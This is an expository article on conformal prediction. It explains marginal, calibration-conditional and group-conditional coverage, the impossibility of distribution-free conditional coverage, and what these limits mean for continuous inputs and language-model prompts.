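# Marginal and conditional coverage guarantees in conformal prediction

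## How conformal prediction works and what its guarantee averages over

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model to produce a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. The user picks a probability in advance, such as 90%, and the set contains the true answer with at least that probability. For a model that classifies photographs, the set might hold two animal species; for a model that predicts house prices, it is normally an interval of prices. The model can be anything from a linear regression to a large neural network. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the sets will be large.

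The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any data distribution, even if the distribution isn't smooth or the model is wrong. It also holds at any sample size. It does require the examples to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The tradeoff for these weak assumptions is that the 90% is an average over several things, including the inputs. A user with one particular input may care about a much narrower average.

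The idea dates from a 1998 conference paper, reposted as Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013), *Learning by Transduction*, on how to attach a level of confidence to a single classification by a support-vector machine. The classifier's boundary depends on only a few of its examples, the support vectors. The method gives the new example each of its two possible labels in turn and counts the support vectors each time. Every example is equally likely to have come last, so if only 5% of the examples are support vectors, the new one has a 5% chance of being among them under its true label. A label that makes it a support vector is therefore suspect.

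That procedure had to refit the model for every new example and every candidate label. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues avoided this refitting in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* by splitting the data, using one part to train the model once and another to measure how wrong it tends to be. Their method, now called split (or inductive) conformal prediction, is the most widely used version.

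### The split conformal algorithm

The algorithm needs a calibration set of n labelled examples that played no part in training the model. It also needs a miscoverage level α, the tolerated probability that the prediction set misses the true answer. For example, α = 0.1 corresponds to a 90% coverage target. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Train a model f on the training data and use it to define a conformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly the candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x. Larger means a worse fit.
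2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true answer. This gives n numbers, S₁, …, Sₙ.
3. Sort them and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new input x, output every candidate answer that scores no higher than the threshold: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

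For numerical answers, the simplest score is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|, the distance between the candidate and the prediction. Step 4 then yields the interval f(x) ± q. For classification, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts from a score of one minus the probability the model assigns to the class. With a threshold of 0.85, the set contains every class the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

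Step 3 gives a finite threshold only when there are enough calibration examples. At α = 0.1 with n = 99 examples, (1 − α)(n + 1) is exactly 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. With n = 9, it is the 9th smallest, which is the largest. With n = 8, the product is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction set is useless because it contains every possible answer, though it is certain to cover the true one. In general, a finite threshold needs n ≥ 1/α − 1, which means at least 9 examples for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

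### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses the rank of the test example's score. Let (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) be the calibration examples and (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) the test example, whose true answer Yₙ₊₁ is not yet known. Let Sₙ₊₁ = s(Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) be the score of that true answer.

Training fixes the score function before the calibration examples are used, so the same function scores all n + 1 examples. If the examples are exchangeable, their scores are too.

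By step 4, the prediction set contains Yₙ₊₁ exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, that is, when the test score has rank at most k among all n + 1 scores, counting from the smallest.

Suppose for now that no two scores are equal. Exchangeability makes the test score equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the chance of a rank of at most k is k/(n + 1):

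P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1).

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator. The coverage probability therefore lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). (When the threshold is infinite, coverage is simply 1.)

Ties between scores can only raise coverage. If equal scores are ordered at random, the ranks are again uniform, and a test score with rank at most k still lies at or below the threshold. The lower bound on coverage therefore still holds, but the upper bound may not. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that coverage is at most the original upper bound plus the probability that the test score ties with some calibration score. In the extreme case, where every candidate gets the same score, every prediction set contains every possible answer.

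The n + 1 in the formula matters most when n is small. With ten calibration examples and a 90% target, the formula selects the tenth smallest score, which by the rank argument gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%. The ninth smallest score would give only 9/11, or 82%, even though 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues checked the guarantee on Boston house prices, using 100 different splits into 382 training, 99 calibration and 25 test examples. With absolute residuals and a 90% target, their intervals covered between 93.6% and 97.7% of the test prices, depending on the regression model. They took this as confirmation, but the coverage was too high. With 99 calibration examples and no ties, the argument above gives exactly 90% on random splits, and 2,500 test predictions are too many for chance to explain 97.7%. Some detail of the experiment probably differed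 from the algorithm as described, though nothing in the paper indicates what it was.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the prediction sets are random samples of the possible answers, just large enough to cover at the guaranteed rate. Coverage alone is therefore no evidence that a model is good, and the size of the sets has to be judged separately.

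The proof depends on not using the calibration data for any earlier choice. A model usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so scores computed on training data tend to be too small, which makes the threshold too small. A subtler mistake is to train two models, compare their errors on the calibration set and then calibrate the better one on that same set. The guarantee no longer applies because the calibration examples helped to choose the score function and the test example did not, so the n + 1 scores are no longer exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this case as an exercise.

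### Three averages in one probability

The property just proved is marginal coverage:

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution of the data.

Marginal coverage averages over three random quantities: the calibration set, which determines the threshold; the test input; and the true answer. The true answer can vary even when the input does not, as when two patients with identical records respond differently to the same drug.

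Conditional coverage keeps the test input fixed and averages over the other two:

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution of the data and almost every x.

"Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of inputs whose total probability is zero. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the two definitions in this form and illustrates the difference with a doctor. The doctor tells each new patient that, given their age, family history and symptoms, they can expect their blood pressure to fall by 10–15 mmHg, and wants such predictions to be right 95% of the time. Under marginal coverage, the predictions are right for 95% of all patients who might walk in, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right more than 95% of the time for older ones. Conditional coverage would require a 95% chance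 of being right for each patient's combination of age, history and symptoms.

A guarantee can also fix things other than the test input. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018; conference version 2012) arranges the possibilities as the corners of a cube. Each guarantee may or may not fix the data the method learned from, the test input, and the true answer, which gives eight notions of validity. Marginal coverage fixes none of the three. If all three are fixed, no randomness remains, and the prediction set either contains the answer or does not. Fixing more gives a stronger guarantee, since a bound that holds in every case also holds on average over the cases.

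The table lists the types of coverage that matter most in practice. One is coverage within a group of inputs, a compromise between coverage at a fixed input and coverage averaged over all inputs.

| Kind of coverage | What stays fixed | What the probability averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | nothing | calibration set, test input, true answer |
| Calibration-conditional | calibration set | test input, true answer |
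| Conditional | test input | calibration set, true answer |
| Group-conditional | the group to which the test input belongs | calibration set, inputs in the group, true answer |
| Label-conditional | true answer | calibration set, test input |

### The average over calibration sets

In practice, a user calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to thousands of inputs. The user therefore needs good coverage from that one calibration set, but marginal coverage constrains only the average over calibration sets. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case that a marginal guarantee permits, in which the user's data lead to 100% coverage with probability 1 − α and 0% coverage with probability α. Average coverage is then exactly 1 − α, but at α = 0.1, one user in ten gets prediction sets that never contain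 the true value.

Split conformal prediction cannot behave like this when the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Vovk proved that, for any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set:

miscoverage given the calibration set ≤ α + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

To prove the bound, we fix an error rate E above α and define t as the level that a fresh score exceeds with probability E, assuming continuous scores for simplicity. The method misses more often than E only if its threshold falls below t, which requires that at most αn of the n calibration scores lie above t. Each score lies above t with probability E, so the expected number above t is En. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a count of independent events strays from its expected value, the probability that αn or fewer scores lie above t is at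 most exp(−2n(E − α)²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for E gives the bound.

For n = 1000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the added term is √(ln 20 / 2000), or about 0.039. At least 95% of calibration sets of that size therefore give coverage of 86.1% or more. A user who wants 90% coverage with the same 95% assurance can run the algorithm at α = 0.061 instead of 0.1, which moves the threshold from the 901st smallest score to the 940th.

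Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat crude here, and the exact distribution of coverage is known when scores have no ties. Replacing each score with the fraction of the population that scores below it turns the calibration scores into n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage for a given calibration set is the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For n = 1000, the mean coverage is 90.0%, with a standard deviation just under 1 percentage point, and 95% of calibration sets give coverage of at least 88.4%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the typical range as 88% to 92% and consider about 1000 calibration examples enough for most purposes.

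Conformal prediction is often advertised as having a guarantee that holds for calibration sets of any size. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true only on average over repeated draws of the calibration set, which a hospital does not make. They trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon, then calibrated it many times on separate small sets with a 90% target. With ten examples per set, average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed, but 19% of the sets led to coverage below 85%. The Beta law predicts 19.7%, because with n = 10 the threshold is the largest score, and the chance that ten uniform numbers all fall below 0.85 is 0.85¹⁰. With 200 examples per set, the problem disappeared.

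Their criticism is valid for a clinic with a few dozen labelled cases but matters little for anyone with a thousand, because the spread in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The user can calculate this spread in advance and compensate for it with a slightly smaller α.

Guarantees about coverage given the calibration set require examples drawn independently from one distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough. Suppose someone shuffles a fixed pool of 100 examples, calibrates on 99 of them and tests on the last. The examples are exchangeable, and marginal coverage is exactly 90% if there are no ties. But the 99 calibration examples determine which example is left, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 1.

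The other condition is that the data are split. Full conformal prediction, the older form of the method, uses all the data for both training and calibration and refits the model for every candidate answer. Bian and Barber proved that it has no comparable guarantee. Whenever no single input has positive probability, there is some training algorithm for which full conformal prediction comes close to the worst case described above, with almost no coverage for a fraction of nearly α of the data sets. The algorithm in their proof is contrived, and ordinary models may well behave better, but the guarantee does not hold for every training algorithm as it does with the split version.

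### The average over inputs

The average over inputs is harder to remove. In a simple example, a model predicts a number, and its predictions are right on average for every input. Half of the inputs are quiet, meaning that the true answer scatters around the prediction with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The other half are noisy, with a standard deviation of 3. The score is the absolute residual, the target coverage is 90%, and the calibration set is so large that the uncertainty described in the previous section is negligible.

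The algorithm pools all the residuals and looks for the one half-width q that covers 90% of them. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the condition is

½ [2Φ(q) − 1] + ½ [2Φ(q/3) − 1] = 0.9.

The solution is q ≈ 3.85. For a quiet input, the interval extends 3.85 standard deviations on either side of the prediction and covers 99.99% of the time. For a noisy input, it extends 1.28 standard deviations and covers 80% of the time. Each kind makes up half of the inputs, so the average coverage is the guaranteed 90%. Almost all misses fall on noisy inputs, where the error rate is 20%, twice the nominal 10%.

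An ideal method would use a half-width of 1.64 for quiet inputs and 4.93 for noisy ones. These average 3.29, so the pooled interval is no shorter on average. It is more than twice as long as necessary for the quiet inputs and too short for the noisy ones.

A group that makes up a fraction p of the inputs cannot account for more than all of the misses, so its miss rate is at most α/p. For half of the inputs at α = 0.1, that limit is 20%, and the noisy half nearly reaches it. The limit is looser for smaller groups. If only a tenth of the inputs were noisy, the pooled half-width would drop to about 1.93, since the quiet majority would dominate the calibration set, and coverage on the noisy tenth would be about 48%. The marginal guarantee would hold even if that coverage were zero. Angelopoulos and Bates give this limiting case for two groups of people, in which the sets always cover the group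 with 90% of the population and never cover the group with 10%. Vovk gives a milder example, in which a method with a nominal error rate of 5% errs for 10% of men and no women, so both have reason to object to the 5% figure.

More data do not reduce this unevenness, which is the main way it differs from the variation across calibration sets. As n grows, the threshold converges to 3.85 and coverage on the noisy half to 80%. A better score can help. Papadopoulos and colleagues noted that plain residuals give every test example an interval of the same length, and they proposed dividing each residual by an estimate of the model's error at that input. With the correct standard deviations in place of estimates, this would restore 90% coverage in both halves of the example. But the guarantee is still marginal, and if the estimates are wrong, coverage can be as uneven as before.

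If the user can tell quiet inputs from noisy ones, using a separate threshold for each group solves the problem. In general, though, the user doesn't know which inputs are noisy, and no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input without assumptions about the data.

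## Why coverage cannot be guaranteed at every single input

A method can achieve conditional coverage by outputting every possible answer for every input, but no useful method can achieve it when inputs vary continuously. Lei and Wasserman proved one version of this result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012; journal version 2014), and Vovk proved another. Both versions apply to any procedure that turns labelled examples into prediction sets, conformal or not.

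### The two theorems

An atom is an input value with positive probability, and a non-atom is one with probability zero. If the input is a measurement of unlimited precision, such as an exact blood pressure, every value is a non-atom and no value appears twice in the data.

Proposition 4 in Vovk's paper starts from a method that has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α under every distribution. It follows that, under every distribution and at almost every non-atom x,

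- P(C(x) has infinite length) ≥ 1 − α, if the answers are real numbers;
- P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every label y, if the task is classification.

The input x is fixed here, and the probability is over the n labelled examples that the method uses. With a 90% target, at least nine in ten calibration sets would give the patient an infinitely long interval. In classification, the expected size of the set is the sum of all the labels' inclusion probabilities, so it is at least 1 − α times the number of labels. At the same 90% target, this is at least 1.8 of 2 labels for a yes/no question and at least 900 of 1000 for a large image classifier.

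Barber and colleagues restate the regression result in a weaker form, in which the prediction interval has infinite expected length at almost every non-atom. This is weaker because the expected length is infinite even if only one interval in a million is infinitely long.

Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that the conclusion holds for every distribution, not only for difficult ones. A method with distribution-free conditional coverage therefore cannot give short intervals on well-behaved data and long ones only where the data are erratic. Even if the answer is always exactly twice the input, with no noise, the method must output infinite intervals at least 90% of the time.

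Lei and Wasserman's Lemma 1 covers only numerical answers, and it describes the prediction sets near an input rather than the set at the input itself. By the lemma, if x₀ is a non-atom in the region where data occur, then with probability 1 over the calibration set, for every ball around x₀, however small, and every number B, however large, the prediction sets are longer than B on a non-negligible part of the ball. The set at x₀ itself could still be short. Vovk's result concerns the set at the given input, but holds with probability 1 − α instead of 1.

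Both theorems give a quick way to rule out claims about a method. Split conformal prediction with absolute residuals, a 90% target and at least nine calibration examples always outputs finite intervals, so it can't have distribution-free conditional coverage. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) applies similar reasoning to inputs with missing features, where the aim is coverage for each pattern of missingness. Its method has a proven guarantee when values go missing completely at random and their absence carries no extra information about the answer. The method's intervals were finite in simulations, which suggests that the guarantee does not extend to the several broader classes of distributions where impossibility results hold.

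### The proof: change the answers where there are no data

Vovk's proof is by contradiction. He starts with a method that gives short sets in some region, then constructs a second distribution under which the method misses too often there. The method cannot adapt because its calibration data are almost never enough to tell the two distributions apart.

Suppose the regression result is false. Then there is a region E of non-atoms, with positive probability, where C(x) has finite length with probability greater than α. For each x in E, some whole number k satisfies P(length of C(x) ≤ k) ≥ α + 1/k. Because there are countably many whole numbers, a single k satisfies this inequality throughout a part of E that still has positive probability, and the rest of the argument uses only that part.

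As an example for the remaining steps, let α = 0.1 and n = 1000, and suppose that for every x in E, the prediction set has length at most 10 with probability at least 0.2.

1. Shrink E until its probability is 0.00005. Since E contains no atoms, it has parts of arbitrarily small positive probability. The chance that any of the 1000 examples falls in the smaller region is at most 1000 × 0.00005 = 0.05.
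2. Define a second distribution that has the same inputs, and the same answers outside E. Inside E, the answer is a random number spread evenly between −1000 and 1000.
3. Generate calibration sets from both distributions together, using the same inputs and the same answers outside E. The two sets are identical unless some input falls in E, so the probability of any event differs by at most 0.05 between them. Under the second distribution, the set at each x in E therefore still has length at most 10 with probability at least 0.15.
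4. A set of length 10 contains at most 10/2000, or 0.5%, of the range of answers. For a test input in E, the method then misses with probability at least 0.15 × 0.995, or about 0.149.

The method must miss with probability at most 0.1 under every distribution, including the second, so the assumption was false. The same argument works for any excess over α, however small, with a smaller region and a wider range of answers.

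Step 2 of the proof is different for classification. If the method includes some label y with probability below 1 − α throughout a region, the second distribution makes y the true label everywhere in that region. The calibration data hardly change, so the method still leaves y out too often.

Vovk's construction leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so knowing that distribution exactly, or having unlimited unlabelled inputs, would not help. The missing information is how the labels are distributed at inputs where no label has been observed.

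Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter proof for the case in which the inputs have no atoms. They pick any input x and any answer y, then modify the original distribution so that it yields the pair (x, y) with a small probability ε. Under the modified distribution, x is an atom whose answer is always y, so conditional coverage requires P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α. A sample of n examples contains the added pair with probability at most nε, so under the original distribution P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this probability must be at least 1 − α. This proves the result at every input instead of almost every input, but unlike Vovk's proof, it requires the guarantee to cover distributions with an added atom.

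A short calculation shows that C(x) has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. If C(x) has length at most a, it leaves out at least b of the interval from 0 to a + b. Each point is left out with probability at most α, so the expected length left out is at most α(a + b). By Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a non-negative quantity is large by its mean, C(x) has length at most a with probability at most α(a + b)/b. As b grows, this bound falls to α for any finite a.

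A distribution-free guarantee must hold even for distributions like the second one, because it doesn't assume that answers vary smoothly with the input. Smoothness is often a reasonable assumption. A patient's response to a drug, for example, doesn't become wildly random inside a tiny range of blood pressures. The assumption is less safe for other inputs, such as arithmetic questions, where changing one digit changes the answer completely.

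### Why the bound is tight, and a gap in the earlier lemma

A method can ignore the data and output every possible answer with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. It then covers with probability exactly 1 − α at every input, under every distribution. Its sets have infinite length with probability 1 − α, and they include any given label with that same probability. Vovk's proposition also applies to randomized methods, so this example shows that the constant 1 − α in it cannot be increased.

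A similar example shows that Lei and Wasserman's lemma is too strong as stated. Let the inputs be numbers, with n = 10 and α = 0.1. The method outputs the empty set if the first example's input is strictly smaller than the other nine, and the whole real line otherwise. Each example is equally likely to have the strictly smallest input, and at most one can, so the method outputs the empty set with probability at most 1/10. It therefore has 90% conditional coverage under every distribution, without a coin flip. But if the inputs are continuous, one calibration set in ten gives the empty set at every test input, contradicting the lemma's conclusion that the lengths are unbounded with probability 1.

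The gap comes from a step in Lei and Wasserman's proof that requires coverage of 1 − α from each calibration set separately, although they define conditional coverage as an average over calibration sets. Their conclusion holds under the stronger requirement, but under the usual definition the correct probability is Vovk's 1 − α. The practical implication is much the same either way, because a method that outputs the whole real line nine times out of ten is no more useful than one that always does.

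### Repeated inputs and text prompts

The restriction to non-atoms is essential. If an input value has positive probability, a method can calibrate only on examples with exactly that input. Their scores are exchangeable with the test score, so the argument for marginal coverage applies to them. Vovk notes that the resulting sets can be narrow once the data contain enough repetitions of the input. With a 90% target, a finite threshold requires at least nine such examples.

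Some data mix the two cases. If 30% of inputs come from a short list of standard values and 70% from a continuous range, the proposition applies to the 70%. A randomly chosen test input then gets an infinite interval with probability at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.

A text prompt is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so there are only countably many possible prompts. Those that each have probability zero therefore have total probability zero, which means that practically every prompt a user sends is an atom. Proposition 4 still holds, but it applies only to non-atoms, which practically never occur here, so it does not prove that conditional coverage is impossible for language models.

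The proof, however, only needs inputs that the calibration set is unlikely to contain. Suppose a prompt x has probability p, and pick any candidate answer y. Change the distribution so that the answer to x is always y, and leave everything else alone. Under the new distribution, conditional coverage requires the method to include y with probability at least 1 − α. The two distributions give identical calibration sets unless x is among the n prompts, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and this is at most np. Under the original distribution, therefore,

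P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ − α ≥ 1 − α − np.

If a prompt makes up one in a million queries, with n = 1000 and α = 0.1, then np is 0.001 and every candidate answer, right or wrong, must be in the prediction set with probability at least 0.899. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the set would contain about 3.6 options on average. The table shows how the bound for this prompt changes with more calibration data.

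| Calibration examples | Chance that the prompt is among them | Minimum probability of including each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 89.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 26.8% |

The bound disappears at about 2.3 million examples. Calibrating on exact repetitions of the prompt takes about nine million, since it needs nine copies.

The derivation treats the language model as fixed, so n counts only the calibration examples. The bound stays the same even if the prompt was in the model's training data and the model answers it perfectly, because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution of answers, including those under which the model is wrong.

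Averaging the bound over prompts, with each prompt x weighted by its probability, gives a bound that a user can estimate, because the terms (1 − p)ⁿ average to the chance that a new prompt does not appear in the calibration set. For any rule that assigns one candidate answer to each prompt, even a deliberately silly one, the method must include that answer with probability at least this chance minus α. If 95% of new prompts are absent from the calibration set and α is 10%, the method must include the silly answer at least 85% of the time. The bound depends on the share of new prompts that exactly repeat a calibration prompt, regardless of how many prompts are possible.

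*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) contains a related theorem for numerical answers and nearly continuous inputs. It assumes that every set of inputs with probability at least δ contains a smaller set with positive probability at most ε/n. Under this assumption, every set with probability at least δ also contains some x at which the interval is infinite with probability above 1 − α − 2√ε. For the prompt above, ε = 0.001 and this bound is 83.7%. For a single rare input, applying Markov's inequality as before gives a slightly higher bound of 1 − α − np, or 89.9%.

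The share of repeated inputs matters differently when the target is the mean answer at an input. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied confidence intervals for this mean when answers lie between 0 and 1. They measured how spread out the inputs are by the effective support size M, the number of distinct values needed to account for most of the probability. As the sample size n grows, no distribution-free interval can shrink to zero length if M is much larger than n². If M is much smaller than n², the shortest possible length is of order M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

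Surprisingly, short intervals are possible when M is between n and n², even though most test inputs have never appeared in the data. With a million equally likely inputs and 100,000 examples, more than 90% of test inputs are new, yet the formula gives a length of about 0.1, up to a constant factor. The data contain about 5000 pairs of examples with the same input, which Lee and Barber use to estimate the error of an initial guess at the mean function. At a repeated input, the answers can be used to estimate both their noise and the distance of their average from the guess, and subtracting the noise gives an estimate of the guess's error. Because the inputs that repeat are random, these errors indicate the typical error elsewhere. The interval is the guess plus or minus a margin based on that typical error.

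Lee and Barber's guarantee is consistent with the bound for rare prompts. It averages over test inputs, so their intervals may miss the mean at some input every time. It also concerns the mean answer, while a prediction set has to contain an individual answer. To cover at a given input without assumptions, the method needs that input in its data, which takes n of order 1/p. Estimating an average error only requires some inputs to repeat, which starts to happen when n is around √M.

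### What remains possible

The proofs rely on a second distribution with strange answers in a small region, so an assumption that excludes this distribution also removes the impossibility. Vovk cites 2009 work by McCullagh and others, who constructed useful sets with conditional coverage under a Gaussian linear model. Under that model, the answer is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, so examples at other inputs help estimate the line and variance that apply at x. But if the relationship is curved or the noise variance changes with the input, coverage can fail anywhere.

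A user can combine such a model with conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend choosing a score that imitates the ideal prediction set under the assumed model. If the model is right and the estimates converge to the truth, the conformal sets approach the ideal ones and take on properties they have, such as conditional coverage in some cases. If the model is wrong but the data are exchangeable, only marginal coverage is guaranteed.

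Weaker assumptions give coverage in the limit of large samples. Lei and Wasserman call a method asymptotically conditionally valid if its largest coverage shortfall over all inputs tends to zero as n grows. They show this is achievable when the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input. The theorems above do not exclude it, because they concern a guarantee at a fixed n for all distributions at once. For any one smooth distribution, a large enough sample has many examples close to x with nearly the same distribution of answers. But for any given n, there is another smooth distribution that changes too quickly to detect with a sample of that size. The sample size needed depends on the unknown smoothness, so a user cannot tell from n alone whether coverage is near its limit.

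Convergence can also be very slow. Lei and Wasserman proved a lower bound on any method's error, measured as the size of the mismatch between its sets and the ideal ones at the worst input. When the input has d dimensions and the density of the answer varies at a bounded rate in both the input and the answer, the error cannot shrink faster than (ln n/n)^(1/(d+3)) across all such distributions. With ten input features the exponent is 1/13, so halving the error takes more than 2¹³, or roughly 8000, times as much data.

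Researchers now mostly accept these limits. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes the practical task as achieving approximate or asymptotic conditional coverage while keeping marginal validity. A finite-sample guarantee is still possible without assuming a model if coverage is averaged over a set of inputs with positive probability, because, as Lei and Wasserman remark, the data then contain repeated observations from that set. But the user has to choose the sets in advance, since requiring coverage on every sufficiently large set again produces very wide intervals.

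## Why demanding coverage on every large subgroup fails too

A doctor might accept unreliable predictions for a few unusual patients, but not for a tenth of all patients. Coverage at every single input is impossible, a result that Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive again from classical theorems about hypothesis tests. Barber and colleagues therefore asked for coverage only on groups of a reasonable size. A method has approximate conditional coverage at level 1 − α with tolerance δ if

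P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of the data and every set of inputs G with probability at least δ. At α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, predictions must be right at least 95% of the time in every subgroup that makes up a tenth or more of the patients. The subgroup needs no sensible description. "Women over 60" counts, but so does any scattered collection of medical records.

Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and requiring the property for every δ above zero gives conditional coverage. A value in between, such as 0.1, could be useful if it didn't make the prediction sets too wide.

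### The simple solution and the lower bound

Any method with marginal coverage of 1 − αδ has the property. It misses with probability at most αδ overall, and the misses within G are only some of those misses, so

αδ ≥ P(miss and Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) = P(Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) · P(miss | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≥ δ · P(miss | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G).

Dividing by δ shows that the miss rate in G is at most α. At α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a user can therefore run split conformal prediction with a 99.5% target. A finite threshold then requires at least 199 calibration examples, or 1999 if δ = 0.01.

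In the earlier example of quiet and noisy inputs, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, this solution requires a 95% target. The pooled half-width rises from 3.85 to 4.93, which raises coverage on the noisy half to the required 90%. The quiet half gets the same half-width, which is three times the 1.64 it needs.

A randomized variant of this solution fixes a number c between 0 and 1 and runs a method with marginal coverage of 1 − cαδ, which covers every large group with probability at least 1 − cα. The variant outputs that method's set with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and the empty set otherwise. The product of the two probabilities is 1 − α, so the variant covers every large group with at least that probability. It always outputs the method's set when c = 1, and when c = 0 it outputs every possible answer with probability 1 − α, like the useless method in the previous section.

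Theorem 2 of Barber and colleagues implies that nothing does essentially better than these solutions. If a method has approximate conditional coverage at level 1 − α with tolerance δ, then under every distribution P in which no single input has positive probability,

E[length of C(Xₙ₊₁)] ≥ inf over c in [0, 1] of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L_P(1 − cαδ).

The left side is the method's expected length, averaged over calibration sets and test inputs. On the right, L_P(1 − a) is the shortest average length that prediction sets can have while covering with probability at least 1 − a under P, even if their designer knows P exactly. The infimum means that the bound uses the value of c that makes it smallest.

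The right side is thus the length the best randomized variant would have if its underlying method were as short as possible. Split conformal prediction can come close to this minimum length. Barber and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Lei and others showing that its length approaches L_P if the model converges to the true mean and the noise has the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution at every input.

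### Gathering the misses into one group

The proof is easiest to follow when the calibration set is so large that the prediction sets hardly vary. Suppose α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and a method misses 1% of all examples. If a group B contains all the missed examples and enough others to bring its probability to 10%, the method misses a tenth of B, twice the permitted 5%. In general, a method with an overall miss rate of m has a miss rate of m/δ on a group of probability δ built this way. That rate can't exceed α, so m can be at most αδ.

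But B is a set of examples, each with an input and an answer, while the guarantee concerns sets of inputs. Whether a patient responds unusually to a drug is partly chance, so there may be no set of inputs that separates the misses from the rest. A lemma in the paper's appendix extends the guarantee to sets of examples. If no single input has positive probability, a method with approximate conditional coverage must also cover with probability at least 1 − α on every set of examples B that has probability at least δ.

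1. Draw a long list of M random examples from B and another M from outside B. All 2M inputs are different.
2. Define a new distribution that picks examples from this list, choosing one from B with the same probability as before. Each input on the list has only one answer, so the inputs from B now form a set of inputs with probability at least δ. By the guarantee, the method misses at most a fraction α of the time on that set.
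3. Compare the calibration set and test example under both distributions. Unless the new distribution picks the same list entry twice, they look like a sample from the original distribution. A repeat has probability at most n²/M, or 0.001 for n = 1000 and M equal to one billion. As M grows, this difference vanishes, and the bound carries over to the original distribution.

The lemma works because no one can tell from a sample without repeated inputs whether an unusual answer occurred by chance or whether that input always produces it. A distribution-free guarantee must therefore hold in both cases.

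Barber and colleagues derive Theorem 2 from the lemma by considering how often each possible answer is in the prediction set as the calibration data vary. They let B, which has total probability δ, contain the examples whose answers the method includes least often. Even these answers must be included with an average probability of at least 1 − α, so the prediction sets have to reach far into the tails. The number c reflects how unevenly the method includes answers.

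### The cost in interval length

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation at every input, and the model predicts the mean correctly. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. With δ = 0.1, the user needs a 99.5% interval, which extends 2.81 standard deviations and is 43% wider than the 95% interval. With δ = 0.01, the user needs a 99.95% interval, which extends 3.48 standard deviations and is 78% wider than the 95% interval.

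The table compares this with other kinds of noise, again at α = 0.05. Laplace noise has a density that falls exponentially on both sides, and the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has much heavier tails.

| Noise | Extra width, δ = 0.1 | Extra width, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% |
| Gaussian | 43% | 78% |
| Laplace | 77% | 154% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 134% | 413% |

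With heavy tails, the interval must be much wider to cover the remaining answers. Far out in this t distribution, the probability of a larger deviation falls as the inverse cube of the distance, so reducing the miss rate tenfold takes an interval more than twice as wide. Gaussian tails fall so quickly that a modest increase in width is enough.

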